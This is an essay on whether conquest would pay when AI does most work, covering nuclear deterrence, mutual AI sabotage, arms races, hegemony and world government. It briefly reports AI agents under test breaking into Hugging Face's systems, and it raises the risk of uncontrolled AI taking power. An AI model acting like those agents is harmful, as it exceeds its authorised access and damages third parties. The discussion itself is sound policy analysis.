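Conquest became rare after 1945, but it might pay again if machines came to do most work. Oil is a good prize because a small workforce can pump it, whatever the local people think of their new rulers. Alaska's oil is safe from foreign armies because the United States defends it, but Kuwait had no such protection in August 1990, and Iraq overran it in about two days. An economy in which machines did most work might be a similar prize, because it too would need few workers.

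A conqueror's account can be written as

*N* = *T* × (*xsY* − *O* − *P*) − *F*

*N* is the net gain and *T* the number of years the conqueror holds the territory. *Y* is the territory's yearly output before the war, *s* the fraction of that output that survives the conquest, and *x* the share of the surviving output that the conqueror takes. *O* is the yearly cost of occupation, *P* the yearly cost of punishment by other states, such as sanctions, and *F* the cost of the fighting.

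### What occupiers took from industrial countries

In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), the political scientist Peter Liberman studied the first part of this account, whether an industrial country yields more than it costs to hold. He left out *F* and *P*, and accepted that conquest rarely pays once they are included. Many scholars thought an industrial country would not yield more than it cost, because a nationalist population would strike, sabotage machinery and work slowly.

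Liberman examined the German occupations of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War and of western Europe in the Second, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, the Japanese empire, and the Soviet sphere in eastern Europe. He concluded that a ruthless occupier could make industrial conquest pay, because a developed country has more to take, gives the occupier more means of coercion and gives the inhabitants more reason to collaborate. Economic historians estimate that France's payments to Germany in 1943 exceeded a third of its national income. Where occupation failed to pay, as in Belgium and in the first months in the Ruhr, Liberman blamed a lack of ruthlessness. He considered it a conservative estimate that a vassal's economy was worth half as much as a committed ally's. In his Times Higher Education review, *Vassals can be good for you*, Alex Danchev described Liberman's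 conclusion that conquest could pay as firm but so heavily qualified as to be almost abstract.

Stephen Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, objected to Liberman's choice of cases. Liberman could study only countries that an invader had subdued well enough to exploit, and countries that fall easily are probably also easier to hold. His sample includes France but not Britain, which fought on in 1940. Brooks also doubted that the Soviet sphere paid. A RAND study estimated that the whole Soviet empire cost up to 3 per cent of national product in 1980, with 64 per cent of that spent in eastern Europe. In 1988 a report to the Soviet premier estimated the subsidy to the eastern European allies at $17 billion a year. Liberman had already argued that those allies spent more than this on their own armies, which served Soviet power. Brooks questioned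 whether Polish or Czechoslovak soldiers would have fought for Moscow.

Brooks's main argument is that *s* and *x* have fallen in the most advanced economies since the Second World War. Firms now spread production across many countries, so an invader captures only part of a supply chain. Firms also depend on foreign investment and alliances with foreign companies, both of which an invasion would drive away. Much of their output comes from the knowledge of skilled people, who can leave or stop having good ideas. Brooks thought no single change was decisive, but together they had greatly reduced the gains from conquest.

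His argument was deductive, since nobody had recently conquered an advanced economy. Russia's invasion of Ukraine offers some evidence about *s*, though from older industries. The 2022 battle for Mariupol wrecked the city's two large steelworks, which had been among the main reasons to want control of the city.

### An automated economy as a prize

Automated production could raise both *s* and *x*. Machines do not strike or emigrate, and they need only electricity, repairs and spare parts, whereas an occupier has to leave workers enough to live on. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a nation's power may come to depend on how many advanced AI chips it has, because AI systems running on them would do the work of skilled people. An occupier can seize chips more easily than it can get a skilled population to cooperate.

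The table applies the account to four invented cases. In each, the territory produced 100 a year before the war, the fighting cost 200, and punishment by other states costs 10 a year.

| Conquered economy | Output that survives | Share the conqueror takes | Yearly take | Yearly cost of occupation | Yearly gain after punishment | Years to recover the cost of the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
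| Industrial, ruthless occupier | 80 | 40% | 32 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| Dependent on skilled people | 40 | 20% | 8 | 8 | −10 | Never |
| Automated, with machines as police | 80 | 60% | 48 | 2 | 36 | 6 |
| Automated, but cut off from foreign chips and software | 20 | 60% | 12 | 2 | 0 | Never |

Cheap policing matters less than whether output survives. If occupation cost 8 instead of 2 in the third case, the conqueror would still recover the cost of the war in seven years.

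The fourth case is closer to the AI economy of 2026, to which Brooks's point about dispersed production applies especially strongly. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, describes the supply chain in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). American firms such as Nvidia design most advanced chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies essential machinery. Brundage also discusses chips that suppliers could switch off remotely if the owner broke an international agreement. An invader who captured a data centre full of such chips might be unable to use them. In 2022 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that an invasion of Taiwan would make his factories inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers abroad.

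A state that could make every part itself would not face this difficulty, but it would have less reason to invade. If it instead spent the 200 on automated plants at home that earned 20 per cent a year, they would bring in 40, more than the 36 from the best conquest in the table, without sanctions. Software is an even weaker motive for war, since a thief can copy an AI model without an invasion. The remaining motives for conquest are things no factory can make, such as land, minerals and places suited to cheap power.

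AI's effect on *O* is also uncertain. James Quinlivan, a RAND analyst, suggested in 1995 that restoring order in a hostile population takes about 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 people. For a country of 40 million that means 800,000, more than the 700,000 troops that Vladimir Putin said Russia had at the front in Ukraine in 2025. Cameras, phone records and facial recognition could reduce the number, but so far these tools seem to have supplemented police rather than replaced them. China recruited tens of thousands of additional police when it built its dense surveillance system in Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs live. Resistance movements can also use cheap drones. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked bombers at their airfields.

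A profitable occupation under automation could be worse for the conquered than the occupations Liberman studied. Germany needed French workers alive and working. An occupier that wanted only the mines and power stations would have no economic reason to let the inhabitants stay, and could expel them.

### The cost of fighting

Drones and sensors have made attacking very deadly in the war in Ukraine. Russia gained roughly 5,000 square kilometres in 2025, less than 1 per cent of the country. Ukraine's general staff put Russian losses that year at more than 400,000 killed and wounded, about 80 for each square kilometre gained. That is an enemy's estimate, but Western estimates are also in the hundreds of thousands. At its 2025 pace Russia would need almost a century to take the rest of the country, although fronts sometimes collapse suddenly, as Russia's did near Kharkiv in September 2022.

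James Fearon, whose model of arms and anarchy appeared earlier, guesses that AI will strengthen this pattern. In his chapter of the Perry World House volume, he reasons that better surveillance and targeting should help defenders more, because attackers have to cross open ground while defenders can stay hidden. But he also notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, so an attacker that adopts a technology first may win before the defender catches up.

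In "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued more generally that in several kinds of conflict, increased investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. When armies are too small to cover a long front, a few more troops on each side help the attacker exploit the gaps. Once the defender can cover the whole front, further increases on both sides help the defender more.

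Their other main example was software. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and the attacker gets in if he finds one that the defender has missed. If each side has a 10 per cent chance of finding each flaw, the attacker succeeds 61 per cent of the time. His success rate rises to 94 per cent when that chance is 50 per cent, but falls to 9 per cent when it is 99 per cent. AI that makes flaws easier to find could therefore make hacking much more dangerous before it makes systems safer. This result depends on both sides having similar tools and on defenders repairing the flaws they find.

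Autonomous weapons also put machines at risk in place of soldiers. Finland kept its independence in 1940 partly because the Soviet Union would have lost too many men conquering it. If machines did the fighting, *F* would be mostly money, and the side with larger factories could keep attacking. A population's determination to resist would protect it less. Fearon thinks the most important military effect of AI may be on who can make weapons most efficiently, but he adds that this depends on reorganising industries and armies, which is slow and political work.

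Armies had not reached that point by the autumn of 2026. They were using AI to find targets in images and to keep drones on course when jamming cut the pilot's signal, but people still directed most attacks. Cyber operations had moved faster, but an attacker who launched AI agents in a war could not be sure where they would stop. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

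### Nuclear weapons

The conqueror's calculation changes most when the target has nuclear weapons, because *F* then includes the possible loss of the conqueror's own cities. AI would have to remove that danger to give any state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue others without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it could disarm them. They suggest that AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to stop any retaliation. They are thinking mainly of superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they compare a state that alone possessed it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But the Spanish conquest owed less to technology than this comparison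 suggests, because Cortés had tens of thousands of Indigenous allies and smallpox killed many of the defenders.

Fearon replies that countermeasures would probably defeat both the disarming strike and the perfect shield. A disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right the first time, with no realistic test beforehand. If it had to destroy 200 targets, and each attack had an independent 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of destroying them all would be 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent it would be 82 per cent, which still leaves almost one chance in five of retaliation. The defender can lower the attacker's odds further by using decoys, moving its weapons, or isolating command systems from outside networks. An opponent can also design weapons to get around missile defence. Worry about American missile defence seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a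 very long-range nuclear torpedo.

Economic growth would not remove the danger either. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of catastrophe. The side that cares more can outbid a richer one, and a government fighting for its survival would normally care more than one trying to take a province.

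Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less reassured. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, and they answer that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They also argue that fear of a disarming strike could be dangerous even if the strike would fail, since a government that expects to lose its weapons may use them early or automate the decision to launch. Weaker nuclear states might be drawn to a system like Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built to retaliate after an attack on its leaders.

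Their disagreement depends mainly on how quickly AI could turn ideas into working weapons. Fearon expects delays that would give rivals time to adapt. If AI compressed decades of military research into a year or two, the defender's countermeasures might come too late. But the attacker would still have to build its weapons and rely on them untested, so Fearon seems more likely to be right about states with well-hidden weapons than about those with small or exposed forces.

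Fearon's argument applies directly to only a few countries. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and just over thirty more have an American nuclear guarantee. He accepts that AI could help an attacker take territory from a state without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from a state that has them. The auction also works less well for allies, because Washington cares less about a Baltic province than the country that would lose it does.

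### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. Sabotage would start with covert interference and could go as far as attacks on data centres. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They argue that states should fear a rival's project whether it succeeds or fails, because success would leave them at the rival's mercy and failure could release an AI that nobody controls. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend clear warnings about what would provoke each response, data centres far from cities, and enough openness for rivals to see what the others are doing.

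A simple calculation shows what the threat depends on. A state gains from sabotage if

*q* × *k* × *L* > *w* × *W*

where *q* is the chance that the rival's project would bring dominance, *k* the chance that sabotage would stop it, *L* the loss from being dominated, *w* the chance that sabotage leads to war, and *W* the cost of that war. Let *L* be 100, *W* 200 and *w* 5 per cent, so the expected cost of sabotage is 10. If sabotage works half the time and the project has a 5 per cent chance of bringing dominance, the expected benefit is 2.5, and the threat is not believable. If that chance rises to 80 per cent, the benefit is 40, and the state attacks. But if the rival has by then spread copies over many sites and sabotage works only one time in ten, the benefit falls to 8. The threat is credible only while the danger is obvious and the project is still vulnerable, and there may be no such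 moment.

Critics concentrate on this problem. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would stop a project, and they find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. They say this could change if an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improved themselves, were visibly under way. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their 2025 reply "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Nuclear retaliation would follow an attack that everyone can recognise, but states would have to decide on sabotage in response to a research programme whose importance nobody can measure.

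The political scientist Karl Mueller writes in the Perry World House volume that some attacks on an AI programme cost so little that a state might try them even if they seldom work. Sabotage might then become frequent without deterring anyone. He also suggests that China might prefer to let the Americans develop the technology first and then use it better, in which case it would not want to stop them.

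### Whether states should race

Supporters of a race argue that if superintelligence would let a state dominate the world, the state must get it before its enemies do. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be that powerful, but argues against racing to build it. If the technology could break nuclear deterrence, a rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. The state could also lose control of the system, which would be as dangerous as a rival's victory. Even if the system stayed under control, the people controlling it would have unprecedented power over their own country, which could end the democracy that the project was supposed to defend.

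Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, both states prefer mutual restraint and race only out of fear that the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, racing alone 3, a race by both 1, and holding back alone 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below 50 per cent. If racing alone is worth 3.8, that threshold falls to 17 per cent, and if it is worth more than 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The conclusion therefore depends on how dangerous winning the race would be for the winner, and governments that think they could control the technology will not share Katzke and Futerman's estimate of that danger.

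Trust also requires a way of checking. Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to be able to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. That has become harder to believe as companies sell their most capable models to the public. Brundage thinks nobody could tell from outside whether a data centre was doing civilian or military work, although special hardware and direct inspection of software might help.

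Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, doubt that a two-sided race had begun. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress had recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. But China did not appear to be trying to reach superintelligence first, and the United States was letting Nvidia sell some advanced chips there. They warn that American talk of a race could provoke a real one. They also recommend sharing research on keeping AI under control, as the United States shared information during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because any state would benefit if its rival could control its own AI.

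### Dominance without invasion

A state could also become dominant by growing faster than everyone else. Tom Davidson examined this possibility in "Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?" (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. Britain industrialised first, but by Angus Maddison's estimates it produced only about 9 per cent of the world's output at its peak around 1870, because other countries copied its machines and its workforce was limited. If a country's machines could do all the work, including building more machines, the number of workers would not limit its output, and its growth might speed up as its economy got larger.

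When growth accelerates, a fixed lead in time becomes worth more each year. In the following invented example, a follower grows exactly as the leader did, two years later.

| Year | Leader's growth rate | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 83 | 55% |
| 5 | 20% | 200 | 143 | 58% |
| 8 | 50% | 500 | 250 | 67% |
| 9 | 100% | 1,000 | 333 | 75% |

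If both had grown at a steady 10 per cent, the leader's share would have stayed at 55 per cent. The accelerating path reaches infinity in year 10, so something must stop it. The limit might be energy, minerals or the time it takes to build factories. The follower could catch up once the leader slowed, and could also shorten its delay by stealing or buying the leader's technology.

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats rapid growth and a sudden "wonder weapon" as separate ways in which superintelligence might shift power. OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates deterrence from the resources that support national power. The distinction matters because a country could outgrow its rivals without being able to invade them. For example, producing ten times as much as China would not enable the United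 States to invade it.

A state that led in AI could get much of what a conqueror wants without annexing other countries. It could buy foreign land and companies, lend money on strict terms, or refuse to supply chips to governments it disliked. European powers gained this kind of control over Egypt through its debts. In 1876 Egypt's creditors took control of much of its revenue, and in 1882 Britain occupied the country. Egypt kept its own ruler, but British officials supervised his government.

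IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* defines near-total disempowerment for China as either the Communist Party's removal from power or the loss of great-power status. These outcomes would affect Chinese citizens very differently. Sweden lost its great-power status without its people becoming poorer, while a government's collapse can bring civil war. But a ruling party may see the two as equally bad and take risks to prevent either.

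### Which states are most exposed

The danger to a state depends mainly on its weapons, its allies and whether a stronger neighbour wants its land.

| Position | Examples | Most serious likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons that could survive an attack | United States, Russia, China, France | Relative decline, and perhaps the loss of marginal territory |
| A nuclear power's guarantee | Denmark, Japan | Subordination to the protector |
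| Neither, with a stronger neighbour that claims territory | Ukraine, Georgia, Guyana | Loss of territory or independence |
| Neither, but no neighbour with a claim | Ireland, Uruguay | Relative decline and dependence on foreign AI |

A state with a nuclear deterrent can afford welfare spending even if a rival's economy is much larger. France budgeted about €7 billion for its nuclear forces in 2025, roughly 0.25 per cent of its GDP. If AI forced it to spend ten times as much to keep those forces safe, the cost would still be well under a third of what it spends on pensions and health care. A nuclear state that stayed out of other conflicts could therefore fall far behind its rivals and still look after its people, as long as its weapons continued to deter attack.

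Most other states have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and that promise would be harder to keep if conquest became profitable. Even in South Korea, which has an American security guarantee, polls regularly find that about 70 per cent of people want the country to have its own. Guyana has no such guarantee and no prospect of building a bomb, and Venezuela claims about two-thirds of its land. In 2024 Guyana's government used some of its new oil wealth to promise every adult citizen a grant of 100,000 Guyanese dollars, about US$480. Guyana's army has only a few thousand soldiers, so its ability to spend the money this way probably depends on Venezuela's fear of how the United States would respond to an invasion.

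## Hegemony, security communities and world government

Guyana can spend its oil money on its citizens largely because the United States would probably stop Venezuela from invading. Scholars call this hegemony, an order in which one state is so much stronger than the others that it can limit their rivalry while they keep their own governments. Rivalry could also fade if a group of states stopped expecting war with one another, or end if a single government ruled them all. Any of these would give rulers less reason to take money and men from their people, and perhaps less reason to look after them.

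### Hegemony

Robert Gilpin, an American political scientist, explained how hegemonies rise and fall in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In his account, a state tries to change the international order when it expects to gain more than the attempt costs, and it keeps expanding until further expansion costs as much as it brings in. A large war usually decides which state makes the rules. Gilpin's examples range from the war between Athens and Sparta to the two world wars.

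The winner's costs then grow faster than its income. It has to pay for garrisons, fleets and allies, while other states copy the methods that made it rich. If protection takes 5 per cent of a hegemon's income, and its cost grows by 4 per cent a year while income grows by 2, it will take 13 per cent after fifty years. Gilpin thought that private and public consumption also tended to take a growing share of a rich society's income, leaving less for investment. Growth slows and a challenger appears. On this account welfare spending does weaken a state, but so gradually that a hegemon can afford it for generations.

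The United States has not followed the pattern closely. At market exchange rates, it produced about a quarter of the world's output in 1980 and still does, although it now spends much more of its income on pensions and health care. Most of China's gain in share has come from Europe and Japan.

Waltz expected hegemony to end differently, with the other states combining against the leader. He claimed in 1993 that hegemony had led to balance in every century anyone could think of. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) examined eight cases from more than two thousand years of international politics in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* and found no general tendency towards balance. Assyria, Rome and Qin beat their neighbours one at a time, because each threatened state hoped that another would do the fighting or misjudged which power was the real danger. Trouble governing conquered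 lands, or the arrival of new powers from outside the region, stopped conquerors more often than balancing did.

Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler, may therefore be the exception. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a post by a reviewer of four books on the subject, concludes that the books' evidence refutes the stronger versions of the theory. A weak version might hold up, but only without Waltz's link between how states behave and how the whole system turns out.

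A hegemon's own citizens can benefit from its dominance. After Rome defeated Macedonia in 168 BC, it stopped collecting the direct tax that its citizens had paid for its wars, and from 58 BC it gave free grain to citizens in the capital. People in the provinces paid for much of this. People in the weaker states may get peace. David Kang counted only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841, although his count leaves out the Manchu invasions of Korea. Korean and Vietnamese kings sent tribute to the Chinese emperor but otherwise governed as they liked, so they did not have to treat their subjects any better.

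### Security communities

Weaker states in a hegemony are vulnerable if the hegemon's government changes its policy. Their safety depends less on one government in a security community, a group of states that no longer expect or prepare for war with one another. The political scientist Karl Deutsch and seven colleagues made the idea well known in 1957. Their book *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* compared about ten historical unions and separations, including the union of England and Scotland, the unification of Germany and the break-up of the Habsburg Empire.

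Deutsch's group distinguished amalgamated security communities, whose members merge under one government, from pluralistic ones, whose members stay independent, like the United States and Canada. They found pluralistic communities easier to create and keep. These needed compatible political values, governments that responded to one another's needs without violence, and behavior that other members could predict.

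Merging two states may not help keep peace between them, as Norway and Sweden show. They shared a king from 1814, and when Norway ended the union in 1905 both sides mobilised troops. They then negotiated a separation with a neutral zone along the border, and within a few years neither expected to fight the other. Deutsch's group also found that heavy military burdens tended to break unions up, which fits poorly with the view that preparing for war builds states.

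Emanuel Adler and Michael Barnett revived the idea in *Security Communities* (1998). They describe how a shared threat or other shock gives states a reason to cooperate. Trade, travel and joint organisations then let officials and citizens learn what to expect of one another, and a strong, attractive state often draws others in. In the mature phase, members leave their shared borders unfortified and plan their defence together. They warn that the process can reverse, because the community consists largely of its members' expectations.

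Citizens save the money that states under anarchy spend on deterring one another, which was a fifth of each state's income in the example adapted from Powell. Members still have to arm against outsiders, but they can share that cost.

A security community also leaves some competition in place. Members of the European Union let one another's citizens move and work freely, and after 2004 more than a million Poles left for Britain, Ireland and other member countries. A government that treats its workers badly can lose them to a neighbour without losing any land. This restores part of the competition for subjects that, in Acharya and Lee's account, rulers ended when they agreed on borders. This competition best protects people who are young and employable. Few pensioners move abroad for a better pension, so they rely on their votes for protection.

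### The North Atlantic since 2025

Deutsch applied his idea of a security community to the North Atlantic, which is now its hardest test. NATO membership had never been enough to create such a community. Greece and Turkey, both members since 1952, came close to war in 1974 and 1996. But hardly anyone thought the United States might attack Denmark or Canada until 2025, when Trump began to talk of taking their territory.

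In January 2026 Denmark and several European allies sent small numbers of troops to Greenland, officially for exercises against threats in the Arctic. That month the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, reported that Canada's armed forces had modelled how they might resist an American invasion, though officials considered one unlikely. Modelling an invasion is far less serious than massing troops on a border, but even a little preparation matters under Deutsch's definition, which concerns what governments expect of one another. Of his three conditions, predictability has weakened most.

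The damage is uneven. France and Germany do not plan for war with each other, and neither do Denmark and Sweden, which fought each other for centuries. If the United States left the community, a smaller European one could survive, but its members would have to pay for much of the defence against Russia that Americans now provide.

### Wendt's five stages

Deutsch thought peace was possible without a common government. Alexander Wendt, a political scientist then at Chicago, thinks such a peace cannot last. *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (Wendt 2003) defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. It would not need a president or a single army, and national forces could carry out its decisions. Wendt thought the European Union was already close to meeting the requirements on a regional scale. He guessed that a world state would appear within 100 years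 but said his argument did not depend on the date.

Part of the argument concerns weapons. Daniel Deudney, another American political scientist, had argued that the right size for a state depends on how destructive weapons are. Artillery made feudal castles obsolete, and nuclear missiles can now reach the interior of any country. Deudney compared a pre-nuclear state to a billiard ball and a nuclear-age state to an egg. Wendt adds that the system of states itself produces these weapons, because states that distrust one another seek a technical lead and their rivals copy the technology.

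Weapons alone would not be enough to bring states under a common government. The philosopher Gregory Kavka pointed out that nuclear states can deter one another, so they may prefer a stand-off to giving up sovereignty. States that would all gain from a common government may also distrust one another too much to create it. Wendt therefore adds the desire for recognition, a motive he takes from Hegel. People want others to treat them as subjects with rights, and will sometimes die for it. Groups want the same from other groups. An order that denies some members recognition is hard to hold together, because they resist when they can.

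| Stage | What states accept | Why Wendt thinks it cannot last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing; any state may conquer any other | Conquered peoples revolt, or equal rivals wear each other out |
| Society of states | One another's right to exist, but not an end to limited wars | War grows costlier, and citizens resist dying when their state's survival is not at stake |
| World society | Peaceful settlement of all disputes | Nobody has to help the victim if one state turns aggressive |
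| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Any state can leave, rearm and withdraw its recognition of others |
| World state | Enforceable law | It can be stable, because leaving is now a crime |

The third stage is a security community that covers the world. Wendt calls the move from the fourth stage to the fifth the most difficult step in his argument, because great powers already have most of what they want. He answers that destructive weapons will spread to small states and groups until even a great power is safer under shared law than outside it.

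Vaughn Shannon objected in a 2005 article that people can choose otherwise, so nothing in politics is inevitable. Wendt partly allows for this by accepting that the world may slip back a stage, but he claims that every step backwards will eventually lead to two forwards. No setback could count against that claim, because the next advance might still come a century later.

Wendt's case also depends on a world state seldom breaking up. Suppose a divided world has a 10 per cent chance of uniting in any century, and a united one a 5 per cent chance of breaking up. In the long run, the world would be united two-thirds of the time. China's history looks more like this than like his final stage. It was divided for most of the period from 220 to 589 and again in the tenth century, even though its rulers regarded unity as normal.

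### Kant's fear and China's experience

Two centuries earlier, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant had rejected a world state in favor of a voluntary federation of republics. According to Wendt, Kant doubted that a government could enforce its authority over the whole earth or that states would give up their sovereignty, and he feared that a world state would be despotic. Kant expected laws to weaken as a state's territory grew, until a soulless despotism collapsed into anarchy.

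Wendt replies that technology has removed the first difficulty, and that anarchy is also despotic towards foreigners, whom a state can kill without answering to them. He accepts that a world state could be a tyranny, but argues that its subjects would keep struggling against it. He thinks nationalism supports his case, because peoples who have won recognition can join a larger union willingly. He suggests that a world state, having no outsiders to define itself against, could define itself against its own violent past, as Germany does.

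Kant had another reason to fear a world without rivals. In an essay of 1786 he wrote that the danger of war was the only thing that still moderated despotism, because a ruler needed wealth to be powerful and people would not produce wealth without some freedom. His evidence was China, which he thought had lost every trace of freedom because it had no powerful enemy. Kant knew China only from books, but we can compare his claim with what historians have learned since.

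After the Qin conquest, China often had no rival of its own kind, but it had dangerous neighbours on the northern steppe. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, argue that this severe threat from one direction encouraged China to unite, while Europe faced several smaller threats and stayed divided. In a working-paper version, *Unified China; Divided Europe*, they estimated that each extra nomadic attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point increase in the long-run probability of unification, or about 16 to 21 points at the average of 2.5 attacks per decade.

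Rival states must arm against one another as well as against outsiders, whereas an empire needs one army on one frontier. Ko and colleagues conclude that unity brought lower taxes and faster population growth in peacetime but made China more vulnerable to occasional disasters. Europe had no single government whose failure could bring down the whole continent.

A comparison between dynasties supports them. The Song, who ruled from 960, faced organised states to the north and kept more than a million soldiers in the 1040s. They taxed far more per head than the Ming or Qing did later, raising much of the revenue through trade and state monopolies. They also opened poorhouses, clinics and paupers' graveyards in the early twelfth century. They still lost northern China in 1127 and the rest to the Mongols by 1279.

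The Qing, who had no comparable rival from the late seventeenth century until the nineteenth, froze the quota for the head tax in 1712. The population more than doubled over the following century and a half while revenue grew much less, so tax per head fell and peasants kept more of what they grew. For a time the government also served them well. It kept large public grain stores, and in 1743 and 1744 it fed well over a million people in the north through a severe drought.

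By the nineteenth century the stores had decayed and the treasury was weak. A British expedition of some 20,000 men defeated an empire of about 400 million people in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842. The Taiping rebellion then killed perhaps 20 million, and a famine in the north from 1876 to 1879 killed at least nine million more. Low taxes had benefited people for generations but eventually left the state unable to protect or feed them.

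In "Violent Conflict and Political Development over the Long Run" (2018), Mark Dincecco and Yuhua Wang explain why Chinese rulers did not offer their subjects political rights. War was common in both China and Europe, but a European noble or merchant who disliked a tax could threaten to move or to support a rival ruler, while a Chinese landowner had nowhere to go. Revolts were the main danger to an emperor, and landowners usually wanted him to put them down, so he could strengthen his rule without granting landowners an assembly.

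China differed from Europe in many other ways, so its history cannot show that the lack of rivals caused all this. It does suggest that ending competition takes away the pressure to extract and much of the pressure to serve. The grain stores are evidence that some pressure remained. Qing officials believed that a ruler had a duty to feed his people, and they knew that hungry people rebelled. If AI made rebellion hopeless, rulers would have only the sense of duty as a reason to feed their people.

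### Restraint without a ruler

Deudney shares Kant's fear of despotism and Wendt's fear of anarchy. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he argues that security requires protection from both, and that the republican tradition offers a third kind of order, which he calls "negarchy". Its members bind one another so that none can attack the rest and no centre can rule them.

His main historical example is the American union between 1787 and 1861. The states kept their own militias, and the federal army had only about 16,000 men in 1860. A divided government in Washington could neither ignore the states nor easily crush them. The union kept the peace among its members for more than seventy years while expanding across the continent, without the large armies that European states maintained.

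The early American union also protected slavery. The constitution obliged free states to return people who had escaped, and nearly four million Americans were enslaved in 1860. The arrangement ended in the Civil War, which killed at least 620,000 soldiers and left the federal government much stronger. Mutual restraint among governments can therefore protect each government's abuse of its own people.

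Deudney favours deep reductions in nuclear weapons and mutual inspection over handing the weapons to a world ruler. States have sometimes managed such reductions and inspections. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The United States left that treaty in 2019, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. Such agreements last only as long as the parties want them, because no central authority enforces them.

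### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" is broader than "world state". In a 2006 essay he defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory. A singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, an AI, or a set of global rules with effective means of enforcement. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he argued that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to form a singleton.

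An earlier essay by Bostrom, "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), gives the strongest reason to want a singleton. Unchecked competition might eventually favour beings that spend nothing on art, play or anything else that does not help them multiply, and might even favour beings without consciousness. Bostrom argued that only a singleton could hold that process back. This is an extreme form of the fear about pure welfare spending. A singleton could pay pensions indefinitely because no rival could punish it for the expense.

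Tyranny would be harder to escape under a world government. Suppose any government has a 10 per cent chance of being a tyranny in a given generation. With a hundred independent governments, about ten would be tyrannies, and their people could flee to the others. With one government, there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone lives under a tyranny and cannot flee. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a totalitarian world government could also last longer than earlier totalitarian governments, because its subjects could not see a better life abroad, as East Germans could by watching West German television.

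Wendt and Bostrom disagree about whether a world government could survive without consent. Wendt thinks the people it excluded would eventually make it too hard to hold together. That has often been true of empires, but only because rulers needed people who could refuse to cooperate. Decoupling would therefore weaken his argument that a tyranny would be temporary. Rendall and colleagues add that a decisive advantage in superintelligence could turn international anarchy into a hierarchy with one state on top, and that an AI beyond human control might take that position itself.

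### Pacing, pooling and the US-China dialogue

Some proposals would limit competition only in AI. One approach, pacing, would let each country keep its own programme but slow all of them together. Another, pooling, would move the most dangerous work into one joint body. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed pooling through a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced systems. Its members would enforce a ban on such development by anyone else.

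The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic work, and the Americans would have given up their bombs once it was operating. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. The order of steps would matter in AI too, because the leading country would have to give up its lead before it could be sure that the others would comply.

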